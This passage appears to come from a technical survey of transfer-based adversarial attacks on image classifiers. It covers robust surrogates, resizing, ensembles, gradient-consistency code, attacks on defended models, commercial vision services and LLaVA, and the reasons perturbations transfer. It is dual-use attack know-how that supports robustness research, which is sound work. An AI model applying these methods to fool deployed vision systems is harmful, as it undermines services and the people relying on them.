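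The advantage of a robust surrogate also depends on the attack's budget. Jiang and Chen's main robust surrogate was another ResNet-50, trained at 4/255. At an attack budget of 16/255, its average rate over four targets was 76.0%, compared with 44.0% for the standard model. At a budget of 4/255, the robust model's rate was 34.9% and the standard model's was 32.5%, but random resizing raised the standard model's rate to 47.1%, making it the better surrogate. A network trained to resist changes of 4/255 may need larger changes before its gradients lead to an error. If so, a surrogate trained at 0.5/255 should lose less of its advantage when the attack budget is lowered.

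### An adversarially trained MobileNetV2

Awad and colleagues adversarially trained their four small surrogates and eight larger targets at 2/255, and compared them with the standard versions. The next table gives the targets' average accuracy after the attack at 16/255. Brackets show the share of clean accuracy lost, because the two groups of targets started from different accuracies: 78.3% for the standard ones and 64.3% for the adversarially trained ones.

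| Surrogates | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% (58% lost) | 48.09% (25% lost) |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% (66% lost) | 13.16% (80% lost) |

Adversarial training made the surrogates somewhat better against standard targets and far better against adversarially trained ones. MobileNetV2 gained more than the other three surrogates. The accuracy of the standard targets, in percent, was:

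| Standard target | After attacks from standard MobileNetV2 | After attacks from adversarially trained MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 21.30 | 11.05 |
| ResNet152 | 28.85 | 14.95 |
| DenseNet201 | 27.00 | 17.30 |
| NASNetLarge | 40.85 | 29.80 |
| ResNetRS152 | 43.80 | 30.15 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 37.70 | 33.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 60.35 | 39.95 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 60.35 | 48.90 |
| Average | 40.03 | 28.15 |

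For the other surrogates, the average fell by only three to five points. Architecture still mattered, because attacks from a standard EfficientNet-B0 left the same targets with 22.79% accuracy, lower than attacks from the adversarially trained MobileNetV2 did. Adversarially training MobileNetV2 with perturbations smaller than 2/255 might narrow the gap if the pattern Jiang and Chen found in ResNet-50 also holds for MobileNetV2.

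Adversarially training the surrogate improved transfer to standard targets for 27 of the 32 pairs, a benefit that Awad and colleagues describe as consistent. Three of the five exceptions were pairs from the same family, such as EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, where the target's accuracy under attack rose from 14.35% to 22.90%. An adversarially trained surrogate is therefore usually the better choice against an unknown target, but an attacker who knows the target's family may do better with a standard model from that family.

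### When random resizing makes transfer worse

Random resizing and padding is the improvement that takes the least extra computation for a standard surrogate, but it weakens most attacks from a robust one. Over Jiang and Chen's four targets, it raised the standard ResNet-50's average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered the robust ResNet-50's from 76.0% to 65.7%. This reduced the robust model's lead from 32 points to seven. On several robust surrogates, resizing alone lowered the success rate by 9.7 points and shifting the image alone lowered it by 2.3. Using bicubic instead of bilinear interpolation roughly halved the loss from resizing and padding.

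Adding random resizing also weakened all ten attacks in their comparison when the surrogate was robust. The largest drop, from 41.8% to 26.2%, was for an attack that already alters the image's frequencies. Springer and colleagues used random transformations with every surrogate, so their results may understate how effective the robust ones are.

Jiang and Chen's explanation is that averaging over resized copies removes noise from the gradient but also changes its direction. They measured both effects with 20 copies per image. The direction changed by about the same amount for the standard and robust ResNet-50s. On the standard model, averaging cut the variance to about 6% of a single ordinary gradient's variance. On the robust model, it increased the variance by 38%, because the ordinary gradient had little noise to remove and the random resizing added some.

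They also describe the trade-off with a simplified model in which the gradient is a fixed signal plus random noise. Let ρ be the ratio of signal to noise, c the cosine of the angle by which resizing turns the signal, and b the noise left after averaging, relative to the signal that remains. Resizing multiplies the squared alignment with the useful direction by

c²(ρ + 1) / (ρ + b)

For example, with c² = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the factor is 1.64 at ρ = 1, so resizing helps, but it falls to 0.92 at ρ = 37, where resizing hurts. These values of ρ are close to those measured for the standard and robust ResNet-50s, but c and b are invented. When Jiang and Chen estimated all the quantities from real networks, the rule predicted the right direction for only two of seven new surrogates. The model shows how a reversal could happen, but it doesn't reliably predict one.

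### Measuring gradient consistency

Their more successful rule measures how much the input gradient turns when the pixels change slightly:

consistency = average of cos(g(x), g(x + ξ)) over five random perturbations ξ

Each value of ξ lies between −1/255 and 1/255, and g is the input gradient. A consistency of 1 means that the gradient always keeps its direction. In PyTorch, this is:

```
def input_gradient(x):
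    x = x.clone().requires_grad_(True)
    loss = cross_entropy(model((x - mean) / std), label)
    return torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)[0].flatten(1)

g = input_gradient(image)
scores = []
for _ in range(5):
    noise = (2 * torch.rand_like(image) - 1) / 255
    scores.append(torch.cosine_similarity(g, input_gradient(image + noise)))
consistency = torch.stack(scores).mean()
```

Jiang and Chen turn random resizing off if a surrogate's average consistency is above 0.92. The standard ResNet-50 scored about 0.64, Swin-B 0.36 and ViT-B/16 0.90, while most adversarially trained ImageNet models scored 0.98 or more. After fixing the threshold, they tested seven ImageNet models they had not yet used as surrogates. The rule correctly predicted the direction of resizing's effect for all seven, although one effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

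It fails in several other cases:

- The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 scored only 0.80, so the rule turns resizing on, which costs 6.6 points against Swin-B.
- On CIFAR-10, standard models scored from 0.872 to 0.937, on both sides of the threshold. The rule wrongly turned resizing off for VGG-16, which would have gained about three points against a standard target.
- On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the rule was right for three of seven surrogates. The effect of resizing there was at most 1.5 points, so there was little to predict.
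- Deciding separately for each image, instead of once for the whole model, cost 7.4 points on ViT-B/16 and 6.4 on ConvNeXt-B.

The rule was right for 21 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, as often as simply checking whether the surrogate was adversarially trained. So the measurement is useful mainly when nobody knows how a downloaded model was trained. Otherwise, a tester can run the attack with and without resizing and report both results.

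### Changing the backward pass

An attacker can also leave the surrogate's weights alone and change how gradients flow back through it. The skip gradient method reduces the gradient from the main branch of each residual block, so that more of the total comes through the shortcut. In the notation used earlier for a MobileNetV2 block, the gradient at the input becomes

g + γ · Eᵀ S₁ M₁ Dᵀ S₂ M₂ Pᵀ S₃ g

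where γ is less than 1. In the earlier numerical example, the shortcut contributed 0.2 and one route through the main branch contributed −0.036. With γ = 0.5, their sum changes from 0.164 to 0.182.

Linear backpropagation instead ignores the masks M₁ and M₂. The forward pass is unchanged, but on the backward pass every unit transmits its gradient:

g + α · Eᵀ S₁ Dᵀ S₂ Pᵀ S₃ g

The factor α offsets the change in size from removing the masks. A third method, the backward propagation attack (BPA), replaces ReLU's abrupt slope with the slope of SiLU, a smooth function. At an input of −0.4, for example, the slope is about 0.31 instead of 0.

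Wang and colleagues applied all three to a ResNet-50, using momentum and a budget of 16/255:

| Backward pass | MobileNetV2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.4% | 14.5% |
| Skip gradient method | 75.7% | 18.9% |
| Linear backpropagation | 81.2% | 18.9% |
| BPA | 94.5% | 41.4% |

These gains may not carry over when MobileNetV2 is the surrogate. All 16 blocks of ResNet-50 have shortcuts, but only ten of MobileNetV2's 17 do. In the other seven, γ would multiply the whole gradient by a constant, which leaves the signs unchanged. BPA also smooths the gradient of max-pooling, which MobileNetV2 doesn't use.

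ReLU6 causes a further problem, because linear backpropagation also passes gradients through units whose inputs are above 6. In the two-pixel network, ignoring all the masks changes the gradient for x₁ from −2.152 to −0.538. Most of the difference comes from the third hidden unit, whose input is 7.0, so a tiny change in x₁ can't affect its output. BPA would have the same problem, since SiLU has no upper limit. A sensible variant to test would keep the mask for inputs above 6 and relax only the one for inputs below 0.

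One similar method for transformers, PNAPA, ignores the gradient through the attention layers and drops parts of the perturbation at random. Using a ViT as the surrogate, it fooled MobileNetV2 on 62.7% of images. A newer method, LL2S, reached 91.3%, so a transformer can be a strong surrogate against MobileNetV2. Wang and colleagues' table doesn't include an ordinary attack on the ViT, so it doesn't show how much either method adds.

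### Retraining the surrogate

Other methods change the surrogate's weights to improve transfer. The dark surrogate model (DSM) method trains a new network to match the probabilities of an existing one. Model alignment (MA) fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its predictions closer to those of a second network. Adversarial weight tuning (AWT) adjusts the weights during the attack to make the surrogate smoother and lead the attack to a flat maximum.

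The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients point towards images more typical of their class. Moving against such a gradient makes a photograph less typical of its class. This should matter to any model that has learned the class well, whatever its architecture. Here are the results in Wang and colleagues' benchmark:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT |
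|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 53.4% | 14.5% |
| DSM | 82.5% | 93.0% | 28.4% |
| MA | 96.0% | 92.4% | 38.4% |
| AWT | 98.6% | 90.4% | 60.0% |
| DRA | 94.3% | 97.8% | 75.3% |

All four weaken the attack on the original ResNet-50 but greatly improve transfer. DRA even fools MobileNetV2 more often than ResNet-50. After fine-tuning, DRA uses the ordinary momentum attack, with ten gradients per image. It beats MEF on both MobileNetV2 and ViT, although MEF computes about 20 times as many gradients. A tester with many images could therefore save computation by retraining the surrogate once. But OPS reaches 90.6% on ViT without retraining, so improving the surrogate doesn't always help more than improving the attack.

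### Attacking several models at once

A perturbation that fools several surrogates is less likely to depend on the details of any one of them. In an ensemble attack, the attacker can average the models' losses, probabilities or logits, and the choice affects how much each model influences the perturbation.

Suppose there are two models and two classes. The first model still gives the true class a probability of 0.99, while the second gives it only 0.01 and is therefore already fooled. The derivative of the combined loss with respect to each model's true-class logit then has this magnitude:

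| What the attack averages | First model, not yet fooled | Second model, already fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| Probabilities | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Logits | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose an untargeted attack uses two surrogate models, and the correct class has a probability of 0.01 in the model it has already fooled and 0.99 in the other. Averaging the losses gives the fooled model 99 times as much weight as the other. Averaging the probabilities weights the two models equally in this case, and averaging the logits always does.

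Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception v3 together. The plain ensemble attack fooled MobileNetV2 on 99.9% of images, but this is a white-box result. On models outside the ensemble, the success rates compare as follows:

| Surrogate | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| All four networks | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |

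The ensemble more than doubled the success rate on every target, but it still failed on two-thirds of images against ViT. All four surrogates are convolutional, so adding more convolutional models may do little to cover the features a transformer uses.

Newer ensemble methods give the surrogates unequal weights or try to reconcile their gradients. Wang and colleagues say these methods outperform plain averaging, but their results don't support this for the four targets above. The plain ensemble averages 54.4% over those targets, compared with 54.1% for AdaEA, 54.2% for SVRE, 55.3% for SMER and 39.7% for CWA.

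An attacker can also build an ensemble from variants of one network. MBA fine-tunes a surrogate and then samples several sets of weights from a distribution around the fine-tuned weights. It fooled ViT on 53.7% of images, far more than the plain ensemble of four architectures. The benchmark lists MBA among the attacks that use all four networks as surrogates. But Ghost Networks, which is in the same group and also uses variants of one model, fooled MobileNetV2 on only 70.6% of images, which is very low for a white-box result. The attacks that use variants of one model may therefore have used only ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

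### Mixing convolutional networks and transformers

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can put both convolutional networks and transformers in the ensemble, but their gradients often point in different directions. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, attribute this to the two types relying on different parts of the image. When they used noise to cover the regions most important to a ResNet-18, accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks but by less than 10% for transformers.

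Their attack, NAMEA, uses this difference. At each step, it:

1. Picks surrogates in random order and takes several small trial steps using their ordinary gradients.
2. Repeats this from the same starting image, but first covers the region most important to each surrogate with noise, so that the gradient has to come from the rest of the image.
3. Adds the final gradients from the two stages, keeping only the part of the second that lies outside the important region, and updates the image.

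Zou and colleagues tested it on nine transformers or related hybrids and eight convolutional networks. The average success rates without momentum were:

| Method | Transformers and hybrids | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20.3% | 27.6% |
| AdaEA | 30.8% | 41.6% |
| SMER | 32.6% | 38.7% |
| NAMEA | 46.7% | 51.0% |

Here AdaEA and SMER beat the plain average by a wide margin, unlike in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Reconciling gradients may help more when the surrogates differ more, but momentum explains part of the difference between the two sets of results. Adding momentum raised the plain average's success rate on transformers and hybrids from 20.3% to 39.3%, while AdaEA reached 44.3% and SMER 48.4%. NAMEA computes two sets of gradients at each step, along with maps of the important regions, so some of its lead over the plain average may come from extra computation.

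## Transfer to defended models and commercial services

Most of the transfer rates so far come from undefended public models. A model's owner can train it to resist perturbations, clean each image before classifying it, or run it on a server and keep its design and training data secret.

### How defenses act on a transferred image

Adversarial training changes the model but not the input image, so the perturbation reaches the first layer intact. The trained model is less sensitive to small changes, and often responds to different ones than a standard surrogate does. The other common defenses alter the image, usually before passing it to a standard classifier.

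The simplest preprocessing steps that can weaken an attack are resizing and compression. Halving an image's width and height replaces each block of four pixels with roughly their average. If the attack changed two neighbouring values in a block by +16 and −16, the changes cancel, but two changes of +16 survive. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it stores fine detail less precisely than broad patterns.

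A denoising network instead estimates the perturbation and removes it. One example is HGD, which Athalye and Carlini reduced to 0% accuracy with a white-box attack. NRP is another trained purifier.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced diffusion purification under the name DiffPure. The method adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into natural ones. After 150 of 1,000 noise steps on a common schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 66/255, roughly four times the usual attack budget of 16/255. This noise hides the fine detail of the perturbation, and the diffusion model fills in new detail.

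Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the right label on a share p of the copies, with p above one half. No perturbation with an L2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that limit is 0.64 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Changing every value in a 224×224 RGB image by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of about 24.3, so the guarantee doesn't cover the attacks in most transfer benchmarks, although smoothing may still stop some of them.

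### Reading the defense columns of the benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested their attacks on five defended targets as well as on standard models. The table gives error rates in percent over all images, for perturbations made on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. For DRA, the ResNet-50 was fine-tuned first.

| Attack | MobileNetV2, undefended | Adversarially trained | Smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
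|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 33.6 | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 53.4 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| MI-FGSM with blurred gradients (TIM) | 46.9 | 41.7 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| Linear backpropagation | 81.2 | 41.3 | 27.9 | 19.9 | 59.9 | 17.1 |
| MEF | 94.1 | 47.6 | 41.2 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 98.6 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| DRA | 97.8 | 70.8 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 |

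I-FGSM's reported success rate is higher against the adversarially trained model than against MobileNetV2, but this may partly reflect mistakes the model makes on unaltered images. Adversarially trained models make many such mistakes, and Wang and colleagues do not report this model's clean error. The model comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), which describes a faster method of adversarial training. Its ImageNet models have clean errors of 39.1% when trained at 2/255 and 44.6% when trained at 4/255. Those figures are for the standard validation set, and the benchmark's photographs are easier. MobileNetV2 misclassifies about 13% of them, compared with about 28% of the validation set.

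The benchmark itself gives a better estimate of the clean error. Perturbations rarely improve a model's accuracy, so the lowest error in a model's column is an approximate upper bound on its clean error. For the adversarially trained model, the lowest is 38.4%, under an attack called ADA. The clean error is probably not far below that, because most of this model's errors don't seem to depend on the attack. For example, replacing I-FGSM with linear backpropagation raises the error by 48 percentage points on MobileNetV2 but by only 1.6 on the adversarially trained model.

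With a clean error of 38.4%, I-FGSM would have made the model misclassify about 2% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 15% for MEF, 37% for OPS and 53% for DRA. A lower clean error would raise all four shares. At 38.4%, I-FGSM's 39.7% consists mostly of images the model misclassifies without an attack, and MEF's 47.6% is a modest success at best. On MobileNetV2, MEF causes errors on about 93% of the correctly classified images.

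The same caution applies to randomized smoothing, which has an error of at least 26.2% under every attack. NRP's lowest entry is 15.3%, and its clean error should be no higher than that, so the attacks caused most of the errors in its column. HGD stops weak attacks but gives almost no protection against OPS.

DiffPure's effectiveness also depends heavily on the attack. Blurring the gradient makes MI-FGSM weaker against MobileNetV2 but raises the error with DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%, probably because smooth perturbations better survive the noise DiffPure adds. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports that AutoAttack perturbations reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero but did little once DiffPure had cleaned the images. The difference in attacks may help explain why Zhao and colleagues, who used attacks designed for transfer, found DiffPure vulnerable.

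Targeted attacks almost never work on the adversarially trained model. Their success rates are between 0% and 0.3%, except for OPS, which Wang and colleagues list at 45.2%. That is surprisingly higher than the 26.0% OPS achieves on an undefended MobileNetV2. The OPS figures for defended models may count any wrong label as a success, not only the chosen one, which could explain the difference.

### Black-box attacks on stronger defenses

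In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's prediction, so errors on clean images did not count. They tested defended models from RobustBench on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Their main comparison had nine transfer attacks and four that query the target, two of which also use surrogates.

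LGV, which attacks several sets of weights collected while training the surrogate further, fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020, it succeeded on only 2.9%. The next table gives the success rates, in percent, of some of the attacks on that defended model and on two of the strongest defended models. The single-surrogate transfer attacks all used a standard WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate.

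| Attack | What it uses | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Surrogate | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Random resizing | Surrogate | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Blurred gradients | Surrogate | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| LGV | Surrogate | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and queries | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Square Attack | Queries | 16.1 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| AutoAttack | White-box access | 43.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

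AutoAttack still succeeds against these models on at least a quarter of images, but an attacker can't find most of those perturbations using a standard surrogate. A larger budget helps only a little. In what appear to be the results for 16/255, random resizing fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 94.6% of images and the adversarially trained one on 12.1%. Taking five times as many steps raised the rate for the adversarially trained model to 14.4%.

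These results show that an attack can have a high success rate on standard models and still pose little threat to defended ones. The 13 attacks don't include MEF or OPS, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested both at 4/255, using 500 photographs that every model had classified correctly. When transferred from a standard ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one, PGD succeeded on 0.4% of images, MEF on 1.2% and OPS on 2.2%. Even on three undefended models of other architectures, OPS averaged only 14.3% at 4/255, compared with 71.9% at 16/255.

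Models that rank higher on RobustBench usually resist black-box attacks better, but Djilani and colleagues found an exception in the second-ranked model, which combines a robust network with a standard one. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models with ordinary adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard network shares weaknesses with the surrogates. Making a defended model larger lowered AutoAttack's success rate but had no consistent effect on the success of transfer attacks.

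Their results also show that robust models are not always better surrogates. When they replaced a standard WideResNet-101-2 with a strongly robust version, attack success on a standard ResNet-50 fell by an average of 35 percentage points, while success on defended targets rose by about six. Ghost Networks, for example, went from 49.4% to 18.0% on the standard ResNet-50 and from 0.5% to 8.2% on the defended Swin-L. The earlier experiments that favoured robust surrogates against standard targets mostly used lighter adversarial training or a perturbation budget of 16/255. Jiang and Chen's robust ResNet-50 also lost nearly all its advantage at 4/255.

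A robust surrogate is usually the better choice against a defended target, as Awad and colleagues found with a perturbation budget of 16/255, but its success rate depends on the target and the budget. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues transferred attacks between four adversarially trained models at 4/255, PGD succeeded on only 5.8% of images on average and OPS on 5.9%.

### Including a purifier in the surrogate

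An attacker who expects a purifier can put one in front of the surrogate classifier and compute the gradient through both. Diffusion purifiers make this difficult because they are random and run their denoising network many times. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that save memory by backpropagating through the whole denoising process one segment at a time.

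Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps as part of the surrogate. Their attack averages the gradient over five random runs at each of 40 steps. At 4/255, it succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images across eight other purifiers, including a simple filter, JPEG compression and DiffPure. Weak purifiers were poor surrogates for diffusion purifiers, probably because the attack could rely on details that diffusion purifiers remove.

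However, the surrogate and the target used the same ResNet-50 behind the purifier, so the attacker had the classifier's exact weights. The experiment shows that keeping the choice of purifier secret gives little protection when the classifier is public. It doesn't show that perturbations made on MobileNetV2 would pass through a purifier and also fool a different classifier.

### Commercial vision services

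The attacker knows even less about a commercial service, which may use private training data and a different set of labels. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service). The study used 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack. The surrogates were ResNets of three depths, VGG-16 and Inception v3. Some started from weights trained on all of ImageNet, while others were trained only on about 5,000 photographs of the ten classes.

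These services return several labels with confidence scores, and the labels don't match ImageNet's. For a baseball, AWS might give "sports" the highest score. The team therefore compiled a list of acceptable labels for each class and service, and ignored any label below a confidence threshold (50% for Google and AWS, 10% for Baidu and Aliyun). They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained. By this measure, an attack on Google or AWS can succeed by lowering the confidence in "baseball" from 55% to 45%, even if the service gives no wrong label.

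With ResNet surrogates, the average misclassification rate was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for AWS and 6.4% for Aliyun. These rates include photographs that the service would have misclassified without an attack. Every attack used the same photographs, so subtracting one attack's rate from another's cancels out those errors. FGSM's rate was 12.3 percentage points higher than that of DeepFool, which makes much smaller perturbations. At least 12.3 points of FGSM's rate must therefore come from its perturbations.

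Only some laboratory findings carried over to the services. FGSM beat PGD by seven points, as one-step attacks often do when neither attack is designed for transfer. But VGG surrogates, which were clearly the best for Su and colleagues, weren't clearly the best here, and a deeper ResNet made no clear difference. Starting the surrogate from full ImageNet weights lowered the misclassification rate by about two points. Success was much more closely related to a perturbation's L2 norm than to its L∞ norm, so two attacks with the same ε can pose quite different risks to a service.

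Mao and colleagues also checked whether the service's response included the wrong label that the surrogate gave the altered image. It did for 2.9% of images on Baidu and 10.0% on Google. They conclude that targeted attacks can work on real services, contrary to an earlier finding that such attacks almost never transfer. Their criterion for success is weaker than in most targeted tests, because the correct label could appear in the same response.

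The rates are now mainly of historical interest, since providers can replace their models at any time. More recently, Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks on 11 defended targets, including Google Cloud Vision. Repeating such a test requires the same clean-image and random-noise controls as a laboratory test, with one confidence threshold for all the images.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in text. Many such models turn the image into features with an encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Attacks on them often use a CLIP-type encoder as the surrogate. Such an encoder can be much more similar to the target than any ImageNet classifier is.

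Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, with perturbations designed to make the correct answer to a question less likely. They tested it with a standard CLIP encoder and three adversarially trained ones, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Perturbations made with the standard encoder transferred poorly to the adversarially trained ones. Because every surrogate included a CLIP-type encoder and the same language model as the target, the results don't show whether perturbations from MobileNetV2 would transfer to these models.

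Springer and colleagues attacked CLIP with perturbations made on an ImageNet classifier. Targeted attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 almost never worked, but those made on a lightly adversarially trained one succeeded on about a quarter of images. Attacks made on a standard MobileNetV2 would probably do about as badly, but those made on an adversarially trained one might do much better. Even then, changing the class CLIP assigns to a photograph may not change a vision-language model's answer to a particular question about it.

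## Why some perturbations transfer and others do not

At the same perturbation budget, transfer rates can range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the attack, surrogate and target. A short calculation gives the condition for a perturbation to transfer. The main explanations give different reasons why so many pairs of models meet it.

### The first-order condition

Write g_s for the surrogate's input gradient and g_t for the target's, both at the original image. FGSM on the surrogate adds ε · sign(g_s) to the image. If ε is small, the target's loss rises by about

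ε · g_t · sign(g_s) = ε × (sum of |g_t| where the signs agree − sum of |g_t| where they disagree)

The surrogate determines the direction in which each pixel value moves, and the target's gradient determines how much that move counts.

Take an image of four pixels and a surrogate with the gradient (3, −1, 2, −2). With ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Suppose three targets each have two classes and a starting loss of 0.3, so the label flips when the loss passes 0.69:

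| Target | Its gradient | Signs that agree | Predicted change in loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, −2, −1, 1) | 2 of 4 | 0.1 × (6 + 2 − 1 − 1) = 0.6 | 0.9, fooled |
| B | (1, −1, 2, 6) | 3 of 4 | 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 2 − 6) = −0.2 | 0.1, not fooled |
| C | (0.6, −0.2, 0.4, −0.4) | 4 of 4 | 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.16 | 0.46, not fooled |

A white-box attack would raise the loss of A or B by 1.0. The transferred perturbation fools A because the surrogate's gradient has the same sign as A's at A's most important pixel. The signs differ at B's most important pixel, so the perturbation makes B more confident in the right label. C's gradient has the same sign as the surrogate's at every pixel, but it is too small for a perturbation within this budget to fool C, as might happen with an adversarially trained model.

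Dividing the rise by ε times the sum of |g_t| gives the share of the white-box effect that transfers, which is 0.6 for A, −0.2 for B and 1 for C. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this ratio for L2 attacks, where it equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

On a real image, a perturbation can transfer even if its signs agree only weakly with those of the target model's gradient. If all the gradient's entries have the same size and 55% of the signs agree, a tenth of the white-box effect transfers. In the earlier example, where FGSM raised a model's own loss by 4.7 at 8/255, the transferred perturbation would raise it by 0.47, or by 0.94 at 16/255. An increase of 0.94 would cut the true class's probability from 90% to about 35%. If the 150,528 signs were random, the effect would typically be only about 0.3% as large as the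 white-box effect.

A tester who has both models can measure the ratio directly. Here `input_gradient` is the earlier function of that name, changed to take the model as an argument:

```
g_s = input_gradient(surrogate, image)
g_t = input_gradient(target, image)
ratio = (g_t * g_s.sign()).sum(1) / g_t.abs().sum(1)
```

The calculation must include each model's own normalization, so that both gradients are taken with respect to the same pixels. The ratio describes only the start of the attack, because both gradients change as the image changes.

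### Similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, so different networks should have similar gradients. Similar gradients can be enough for transfer, because a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the target's gradient and a sufficiently large ε.

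Goodfellow and colleagues tested this explanation on MNIST by crafting adversarial images on a maxout network, a type of deep network. They then showed the images to two shallow models: softmax regression, which is linear, and an RBF network, which responds only to images close to a stored pattern. When the maxout network and softmax regression were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The higher agreement with the linear model supports the explanation, although the researchers say it doesn't account for every transferred error.

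The evidence from ImageNet is less favourable to the linear account. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and found that the models' gradients were orthogonal to one another. They concluded that perturbations are not highly aligned with the weights of other ImageNet models, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reported nonlinearity along the FGSM direction, which also counts against the linear account.

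Perturbations can still transfer between models whose gradients are nearly orthogonal. A cosine of 0.05 is an angle of 87°, but it is about 19 times the typical cosine between random directions in 150,528 dimensions. An attacker can compensate for weak alignment with a larger perturbation. Liu and colleagues could fool a model with a root-mean-square change of less than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, but those images transferred poorly. With a change of about 23, images made to fool one model reduced the others' accuracy to 5–39%. These results are consistent with weak alignment but don't prove it, because a linear estimate is unreliable for changes this large. They are, however, evidence against the idea that ImageNet models have closely matching gradients.

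### Shared directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent directions fool two models at once. Their method uses the geometric fact that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular steps of a given length can each raise the loss by at least a fraction α of what a step of that length along the gradient would. For example, if a step along the gradient raises the loss by 10 and a rise of 2 is enough to fool the model, then α is 0.2 and up to 25 perpendicular directions work.

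They applied this to pairs of MNIST networks with an L2 limit of 5:

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 63% |

The fully connected networks shared more than half of the directions, but the convolutional networks shared only 15%. This makes it doubtful that large convolutional classifiers share many directions, although the experiment didn't include any ImageNet models.

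Tramèr and colleagues also found that, along the adversarial direction, one network's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the original image and only 0.32 from a second network's boundary. A perturbation that goes somewhat beyond the surrogate's boundary will therefore often cross the target's as well.

Researchers can find some transferable directions without using a model. One team altered handwritten 3s and 7s by moving each image along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The models shared this weakness because it was present in the data.

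Training two models on the same data doesn't guarantee that perturbations will transfer between them, however. The team added a two-pixel pattern to the images of 3s and 7s. Only the product of the two pixel values identified the digit, so a quadratic model could use the pattern but a linear model couldn't. Before the change, perturbations transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each model, but neither model's perturbations fooled the other. Two accurate models that are both vulnerable to small perturbations can therefore rely on different patterns in the same images.

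### Fragile features in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that many perturbations change patterns that help to classify ordinary images. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over images x is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A faint texture with a value of +0.05 in cats and −0.05 in dogs would distinguish them perfectly, but a change of 0.1 would reverse it. Models trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses a feature in one model should affect the others.

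Their main experiment trains a new network on images that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training image of class y and choose another class t.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a standard network classify the image as t.
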